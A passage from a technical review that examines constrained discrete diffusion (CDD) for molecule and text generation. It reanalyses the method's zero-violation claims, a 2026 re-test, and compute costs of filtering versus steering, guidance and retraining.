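This is stronger evidence because RDKit scored the molecules, rather than the surrogate that steered their generation. Any molecule that the surrogate scored too favorably could therefore have been counted as a violation.

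*Constrained Molecular Generation with Discrete Diffusion for Drug Discovery*, by Cardei, Christopher and colleagues, is a follow-up to the main paper. It gives an example in which CDD replaced a triple bond with a double bond and lowered the score from 4.62 to 4.41, only 0.09 below the limit of 4.5. If the surrogate often made errors larger than this, some molecules should have ended up just above the limit. But RDKit rejected none of the 3,090 valid molecules produced in the runs at the four limits.

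However, the violation rate covers only valid molecules. At the limit of 3.0, CDD produced 353 valid molecules, compared with 895 for the base model. With no violations in 353 samples, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 0.85%. At the looser limits, CDD produced between 863 and 938 valid molecules, and the bounds are about 0.3%.

One baseline produced 1,023 valid molecules, so each model presumably had at least that many attempts. At least 670 of CDD's attempts at the 3.0 limit therefore produced no valid molecule. If the requirement is a valid molecule that scores at most 3.0, CDD failed in about two-thirds of its attempts.

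Invalid strings may also hide some of the surrogate's errors. RDKit can't score a string that doesn't describe a molecule, but the surrogate returns a number for any string. It was trained only on real molecules, so its scores for invalid strings are unreliable. The correction loop can therefore reach a passing surrogate score by making the string invalid, and the violation rate then excludes that string.

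Counting acceptable molecules avoids this problem. The next table shows each method's number of valid molecules multiplied by the share that met the limit. The last column comes from the follow-up paper and counts only molecules that were valid, not in the training data and within the 3.0 limit.

| | Valid, at most 3.0 | Valid, at most 4.0 | Valid, at most 4.5 | Novel, at most 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
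| Base diffusion model | 95 | 375 | 557 | 21 |
| Autoregressive model with FUDGE | 822 | 836 | 840 | 6 |
| CDD, run with each limit | 353 | 936 | 938 | 36 |

CDD beats its own base model at every limit. At a limit of 3.0, though, FUDGE produced more than twice as many acceptable molecules, and discarding its 11.1% of violations would have given it a zero violation rate too. But nearly all of FUDGE's molecules were already in the training data. CDD produced the most molecules that were both new and easy to make, with 36. The closest competitor, a diffusion model guided by a classifier, produced 28, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

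The abstract's novelty claim depends on how new molecules are counted. In the main paper's count, which includes molecules that are hard to make, the base model had 345 new molecules and CDD had between 36 and 121, depending on the limit. CDD's molecules scored higher on a standard 0-to-1 measure of drug-likeness, though, at 0.58 to 0.63 compared with 0.47 for the base model.

None of this shows that a laboratory could make the molecules.

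### Structural alerts

In the follow-up paper, CDD also had to avoid three-membered rings that contain an atom other than carbon. These rings are strained and reactive, and chemists associate them with damage to DNA. They appeared in 16.9% of the base model's valid molecules and in none of CDD's. RDKit found the rings during sampling and a program then removed them, so this result directly tests whether the repairs worked. CDD produced 351 valid new molecules, about as many as the base model's 345, so the repairs did not reduce the useful output.

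The group's project page, *Constrained Discrete Diffusion for Language, Chemistry, and Code*, reports a later result for the five-filter system described in the section on discrete diffusion. It lists zero filter violations, but counts only 392 of an average of 452 novel molecules per run as non-toxic. Either the non-toxic count uses a different test from the filters, or the violation count leaves out about 60 molecules per run.

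### Novelty

CDD's novelty search is guaranteed to find an unseen string if it has enough time, so the 0% violation rate mainly confirms that the code works. The number of valid and novel molecules is more informative. CDD produced 511, which is 48% more than the best baseline's 345.

The researchers define a violation as a valid molecule that isn't novel. CDD had no violations, so its 511 novel molecules must be all the valid ones it produced, compared with 895 valid molecules from the base model. The search checks whether a string is in the database, so an invalid string, which describes no molecule, always passes. Roughly speaking, the base model produced 550 known molecules, and the search turned about 170 of them into new molecules and the rest into invalid strings.

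Whether all 511 are new depends on how the researchers compared them with the database. Cardei and colleagues write that the program decodes the sequence and checks that it is absent from the dataset. Neither paper mentions first converting the molecules to a standard spelling. If the program compared raw strings, known molecules spelled differently would count as novel, and two spellings of the same new molecule would count twice.

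If the final evaluation did use a standard spelling, the zero shows that the search did not simply respell known molecules, which the method alone does not guarantee. If it didn't, 511 is an upper limit. Anyone who has the output can check this by converting the 511 strings with RDKit, which takes seconds.

The follow-up paper's headline figure, a 203.4% increase in novel molecules, comes from a comparison in which all the models were also steered toward drug-likeness. CDD produced 355 novel molecules and the best baseline produced 117, but steering had greatly reduced the baselines' output. The unsteered base model produced 345, with an average drug-likeness of 0.46, compared with 0.59 for CDD. So in this setting, CDD improved drug-likeness while producing about as many novel molecules as the unsteered model.

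### Letter counts and word positions

The last two experiments tested instructions with one checkable answer. In the first, the models had to count how many times a letter occurs in a word, such as the r's in "strawberry". In the second, they had to write a sentence with a given word in a given position. "Tuned" means the researchers had fine-tuned the model on examples of the task.

| Violation rate | Letter count | Word position |
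|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, not tuned | 100% | 97.6% |
| GPT-2, tuned | 5.0% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, not tuned | 100% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, tuned | 9.1% | 93.6% |
| Base diffusion model, tuned | 54.5% | 97.5% |
| CDD | 0% | 0% |

For the letter counts, CDD got the answer from an external program that the baselines did not have. An autoregressive model could use the program just as easily, by writing the sentence up to the number and having the program fill it in. The result shows that a model with a counting tool beats models without one. The correction reduced fluency only slightly, raising perplexity from 16.9 to 17.9.

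The word-position task is a better test of the case for diffusion. Tuning on examples written by GPT-4, a much larger model that does well on the task, barely helped the small models. CDD can place the word in its draft, which a left-to-right model cannot. But its zero violations still follow from the procedure, provided the program correctly matches words to tokens.

It is harder to tell whether the rest of the sentence fits the word. Because CDD makes the change while other positions can still change, the model can adapt the text around it. Perplexity rose from 21.9 to 26.6, within the margins of error, which suggests that the sentences remained coherent. The experiment did not include a comparison with base-model sentences that had the word inserted after generation, so it does not show how much the early correction helps.

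### The 2026 re-test

In May 2026, Tomasi and colleagues at Spotify published results for their own version of CDD on three new tasks. It raised the success rate on all three, but each rate remained far below 100%.

| | Base diffusion model | CDD | Tomasi and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories with at least ten ocean words | 0.5% | 38.0% | 92.1% |
| Molecules with a weight of at least 350 | 29.4% | 42.2% | 48.5% |
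| The same, as a share of valid molecules | 49% | 71% | 97% |
| Playlist tracks in the requested subgenre | 1.14% | 9.18% | 9.28% |

The third row recalculates the second with the denominator that Cardei and colleagues use. Only 59.7% of the strings CDD generated in this test were valid molecules, and the second row counts the rest as failures. Excluding them improves CDD's result considerably, but 29% of its valid molecules still violated the constraint.

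There are good reasons not to read this as a failed replication. The tasks are different, and the researchers were testing a competitor to their own method. They tuned the two methods unequally, reporting the best of seven configurations for theirs on the molecule task and listing only two for CDD. Those two appear to allow 5 rounds of 10 gradient steps per correction, while Cardei and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 rounds of 100 steps in their synthesizability experiment.

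The story results look as if the search stopped too early. CDD's stories averaged 8.1 ocean words, not far short of the required ten, and their word frequencies had moved only about half as far from the base model's as those of the competing method. The decoding may also have differed. CDD's constraint applies to the most likely tokens, so it would lose some of its effect in an implementation that draws tokens at random, as Tomasi and colleagues' own method does.

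The new constraints, however, are simpler than a neural toxicity score: a minimum number of words on a topic and a minimum molecular weight. If CDD needs a thousand rounds to meet them, that is a practical limitation, and the re-test shows what can happen when a user allows fewer rounds. The re-test result also fits the theory, which doesn't guarantee that each correction succeeds. The original zero-violation results therefore apply to particular tasks and settings, and a user can't assume they will hold for a new constraint.

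The playlist figures measure the share of generated tracks that carry the right subgenre label, not the share of playlists that meet a limit. The model receives the first 20 tracks of a playlist and generates the next 30, which are then scored. Each of its tokens stands for a cluster of tracks that sound alike rather than a single track. Most clusters mix several genres, so even a perfect choice of clusters would leave many tracks with the wrong label.

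In a smaller test with 200 playlists, CDD had to produce synthwave, a style of electronic music. It fully satisfied the constraint at the level of clusters, but only 24.8% of the tracks were labeled synthwave. The playlists were also nearly identical. On a scale where 0 means that all playlists contain the same items, CDD scored 0.028, compared with 0.977 for the base model.

Tomasi and colleagues' method had a similar problem on LLaDA-8B, a larger diffusion language model. All 1,000 stories contained at least ten ocean words, and their perplexity was 8.6, far better than the 25.3 of the smaller model's stories. But some of the texts just repeated "ocean ocean ocean", which has low perplexity because it is very easy for a language model to predict.

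## Cost and output quality of the three routes compared

A fair comparison of the three routes counts what each one spends per acceptable output. Suppose the base model takes t seconds per output and a share Z of its outputs pass. Filtering then costs t/Z seconds per acceptable output. If a steering method takes c times as long per output and raises the passing share to Z′, steering followed by a filter costs c·t/Z′. Steering is therefore cheaper when

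Z < Z′/c.

A method that always succeeds but takes ten times as long per sample is faster than filtering only if fewer than 10% of the base model's samples pass.

### CDD's running times

Cardei and colleagues timed Constrained Discrete Diffusion (CDD) on the toxicity task, with texts of 1,024 tokens and 100 denoising steps.

| Seconds per text | Mean | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
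| Base diffusion model | 4.59 | 4.49 | 4.74 |
| CDD, limit 0.75 | 63.71 | 9.56 | 10.21 |
| CDD, limit 0.50 | 230.89 | 9.62 | 10.46 |
| CDD, limit 0.25 | 401.15 | 9.67 | 11.71 |

At the strictest limit, three quarters of the texts took less than 12 seconds to generate, so the slowest quarter must have averaged about 26 minutes. A typical text took about twice as long as an unconstrained one, probably because the program has to run the toxicity classifier during denoising even when nothing needs correcting.

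The group's project page, *Constrained Discrete Diffusion for Language, Chemistry, and Code*, calls CDD's overhead "negligible" and contrasts it with slowdowns of 85 times for PPLM and 134 to 143 times for FUDGE. Those figures compare mean times, and by the same measure CDD's slowdown is 87 times at the 0.25 limit, 50 times at 0.50 and 14 times at 0.75. The paper itself lists the extra computation as a limitation.

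CDD's settings also trade speed against fluency. In the test of 36 settings, the one chosen for the main experiment averaged 259 seconds per text, with a perplexity of 54. The fastest averaged 86 seconds, but its perplexity was 69.

### The missing baseline

Cardei and colleagues did not time rejection sampling, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The base model broke the 0.25 limit 32.1% of the time, so a filter would need about 1.5 draws (1/0.679) per accepted text. At 4.59 seconds per draw, it would reach the same zero violation rate in roughly 7 seconds, plus one classifier run per draw. That is about a sixtieth of CDD's mean time and also less than its median. By the rule above, a method that takes 87 times as long as one draw is faster than filtering only when the acceptance rate is below about 1.1%.

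Some prompts may have acceptance rates far below the average. Rejection would be as slow as CDD if it needed 87 draws on average, which would happen if, for instance, 32% of the prompts gave an acceptable text only once in 270 draws and the rest gave one on every draw. Cardei and colleagues do not report acceptance rates for individual prompts, so their data can't rule this out.

The estimate also combines two set-ups. The violation rate comes from texts of 100 tokens, but the timing runs used texts of 1,000 tokens and a tenth of the usual denoising steps. Longer texts have more chances to break the limit. If every 100 tokens passed independently with probability 0.679, only about 2% of the long texts would pass, and rejection would take around 240 seconds. However, CDD's times suggest that the long texts broke the limit much less often than this, because three quarters of them finished within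 a few seconds of the median, which leaves little time for corrections.

### When steering is cheaper

*Search-Augmented Masked Diffusion Models for Constrained Generation* reports yields and times for SearchDiff, the method that edits each draft one token at a time. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures. All counts include only new, distinct sequences.

| Task | Base model's pass rate | Filtering: seconds per acceptable output | SearchDiff: seconds per acceptable output |
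|---|---|---|---|
| Peptides | 52% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Molecules, synthetic accessibility at most 4 | 12% | 5.8 | 8.6 |
| Transfer RNAs | 2.5% | 33 | 11 |
| Molecules, accessibility at most 3 and drug-likeness at least 0.6 | 0.12% | 570 | about 20 |

As expected, search beats filtering in the third and fourth rows, where acceptable outputs are rare. The first two rows show that the time search adds also matters. For peptides, search adds only 50% to the time per sequence, so it beats filtering even though half the base model's peptides pass. In the second row, search takes more than five times as long per molecule and does worse than filtering. That figure is for SearchDiff's fastest setting with local search, which starts from one candidate per step. With 32 candidates, the time rises to 23 seconds.

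SearchDiff's molecules in the second row also had a higher average drug-likeness than the base model's, 0.67 compared with 0.48, because the search maximized drug-likeness too. The last row is the least certain, because the base model produced only about one acceptable molecule per 1,024 attempts and the SearchDiff figure assumes 32 candidates.

The Spotify re-test of CDD fits the same rule. Tomasi and colleagues report that CDD took 7.28 times as long as unconstrained sampling, while their method took 1.03 times as long. The next table combines these factors with the success rates from the previous section. Its unit is the time the base model needs for one output.

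| Cost per acceptable output | Filter only | CDD and filter | Tomasi and colleagues' method and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories with at least ten ocean words | 200 | 19 | 1.1 |
| Molecules with a weight of at least 350 | 3.4 | 17 | 2.1 |

CDD uses a tenth as much compute as filtering on the stories and five times as much on the molecules. The method that uses less compute does better on both, though it works only for constraints that can be written as sums over tokens.

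### Learned guidance against rejection

*Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* (Jaiswal and Farooque, 2026) applies the look-ahead idea to diffusion models and compares it directly with rejection. A small network is trained on pass-or-fail labels of finished examples to estimate the probability that a noisy sample will end up meeting the constraint. During sampling, the gradient of this estimate steers the base model, whose weights do not change. Each guided step takes about 6% longer than an ordinary one.

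The constraints applied to small photographs and included a minimum share of red pixels. The base model met two of them 30.8% and 22.5% of the time, and rejection took 3.0 and 4.2 times as long as guidance to sample each acceptable image. Jaiswal and Farooque then raised the red-pixel threshold until only 1.7% of the base model's images passed. Rejection then needed about 59 draws per acceptable image, while 95.5% to 99.0% of guided images passed, so rejection took 53 to 55 times as long. These figures exclude the time spent training the network.

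Rejection is exact, so its accepted images also serve as a baseline for measuring distortion. For the original red-pixel constraint, they had an FID of 48.4 (lower is better). Guided images had an FID of 48.8, and 97.2% met the constraint. Stronger guidance raised the pass rate to 100% but worsened FID to 58.2. Filtering the images from the weaker guidance would remove the remaining violations and require about 3% more draws.

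Molecule generation showed a similar trade-off. Guidance raised the pass rate on a drug-likeness filter from 54.3% to 96.8% but lowered the share of distinct molecules from 98.0% to 83.2%. Much stronger guidance added less than three points to the pass rate and reduced the distinct share to 63.2%. With Stable Diffusion, guidance toward grayscale images raised the pass rate from 7.2% to only 60.0%, so a hard constraint would still require a filter.

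### Text models at similar cost

For autoregressive models, masking takes the least computation to get a valid output, but exact sampling can take only slightly more. Parys and colleagues compared methods on 1,034 database questions. Their filter, CARS, records openings that cannot lead to a valid output.

| Method | Generations per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Token masking | 1.00 | 52.5% |
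| CARS | 1.11 | 57.8% |
| Plain rejection | 2.06 | 57.6% |
| Ten weighted particles | 10.00 | 56.7% |

Here 11% more generations removed masking's distortion and raised accuracy by about five points. The choice was less clear for molecules. Masking needed 100 generations to produce 100 strings that fit the grammar, while CARS needed 183. RDKit could parse 70% of masking's strings and 87% of CARS's, so masking took 1.4 generations per usable molecule and CARS took 2.1. But only 72% of masking's molecules belonged to the requested chemical class, compared with 85% for CARS. Parys and colleagues expect CARS to help most when fewer than about half of the unconstrained outputs pass and the grammar allows few tokens at each position.

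*BriConstrain* (Magar, Hertz and colleagues, 2026) designs Lego models part by part, and no two parts may overlap. It lists the ways a new part could attach, checks each for collisions, and masks tokens that lead only to colliding placements. The alternative is to redraw each colliding part up to eight times.

| Collision-free builds | Unconstrained | Redrawing parts | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
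| First model | 30.9% | 74.3% | 90.8% |
| Second model | 14.6% | 32.8% | 65.2% |

Masking also used about 60% as much computation as redrawing, so each collision-free build took about half as much with the first model and under a third as much with the second. Part of this advantage depends on the collision checker. A second checker passed 64.1% of the first model's masked builds and 50.8% of its redrawn ones. With the second model, masking also lowered a score for how well builds matched their captions from 0.296 to 0.262, while redrawing raised it to 0.340.

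Redrawing parts keeps each part once it fits, so it distorts the distribution much as a mask does. Filtering whole builds from the first model would avoid this distortion and take about 3.2 attempts per collision-free build, but Magar and colleagues do not report testing this.

### Correcting early or repairing at the end

A program could also let the base model finish and then repair its output. SearchDiff's ablation tests something close to this by searching only at the last denoising step.

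| | No search | Last step only | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable molecules, out of 1,024 | 110 | 500 | 514 |
| Sudoku puzzles solved | 93.2% | 92.2% | 96.5% |
| Logic puzzles (SAT) solved | 9.6% | 11.4% | 76.0% |

Late repair works nearly as well as constant correction for molecules but is almost useless for the logic puzzles, although the base model's success rate is about the same on both tasks. This is partly because of how the conditions interact. Changing one atom can make a molecule easier to synthesize and leave the rest intact. Each logic puzzle has 45 conditions on seven variables, and few of the 128 possible answers satisfy them all. A variable appears in about 19 conditions on average, so changing it to fix one condition can break several others.

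The design of the test probably also explains much of the gap. Under the published algorithm, the search can change only variables that are still open, and by the last of 20 steps the sampler has fixed nearly all seven. When the model used a single denoising step, with every variable open, one search solved 71.5% of the puzzles, and searching through all 20 steps added only 4.5 points. The advantage therefore comes mainly from searching before the sampler fixes the variables, and a repair program that could change all of them might do almost as well as SearchDiff.

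### When retraining pays for itself

Retraining costs a fixed amount at the start and then makes every output cheaper. *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that a fine-tuned model needs no extra computation during sampling, but that training is expensive and usually requires many labels or a good reward signal. If training uses K draws and raises the acceptance rate from Z to Z′, it pays off once the number of outputs exceeds

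K / (1/Z − 1/Z′).

In Kim and colleagues' "amazing" task, training could use 800,000 draws, and it reduced the draws needed per accepted text from 435 to 2.4. The operator would recover the draws used in training after generating about 1,850 texts, or a few times that number if the computation for updating the weights is included. If the same training budget raised the acceptance rate in CDD's toxicity task from 0.68 to 0.95, each text would need only 0.42 fewer draws, and the operator would have to generate about 1.9 million texts to recover the draws used in training.

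A low acceptance rate therefore makes retraining more valuable, but it also makes training data scarce. Some methods respond by keeping a fixed share of the samples however few pass, as *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) describes. This changes the training target, because the kept samples can include violations. If one sample in 1,000 passes and the method keeps the best 1%, nine in ten of its training examples violate the constraint.

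Retraining can also speed up enforcement during sampling. Lipkin and colleagues show that their token-level rejection method runs faster when the model follows the constraint more closely. A retrained model still needs a final check, as in GUARD. Magar and colleagues cite 58 seconds per Lego build for a system trained with reinforcement learning and 895 seconds for an older one that undoes mistakes and tries again, although the two systems differ in other ways.

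### When the constraint changes

The routes differ most in how much work a new constraint creates.

| | New limit on the same score | New kind of constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Change one number | New checker |
| SearchDiff | Change one number | New program that measures violations |
| CDD | Change one number | New surrogate or correction program |
| Learned guidance | New labels and a new small network | New labels and a new small network |
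| Retraining | New training run | New training run |

Learned guidance is less rigid than the table suggests, because separately trained networks can be combined. When Jaiswal and Farooque used two such networks to guide molecule generation, the share of molecules that met both constraints rose from 39.6% to 78.3%.

Changing one number can still change which route needs the least compute. With CDD, lowering the toxicity limit from 0.75 to 0.25 raises the mean time from 64 to 401 seconds, while the estimated time for filtering rises only from 5.5 to 6.8 seconds. With SearchDiff's molecules, filtering needs less compute than search under the original constraint, but nearly 30 times as much with a tighter accessibility limit and an added drug-likeness requirement.
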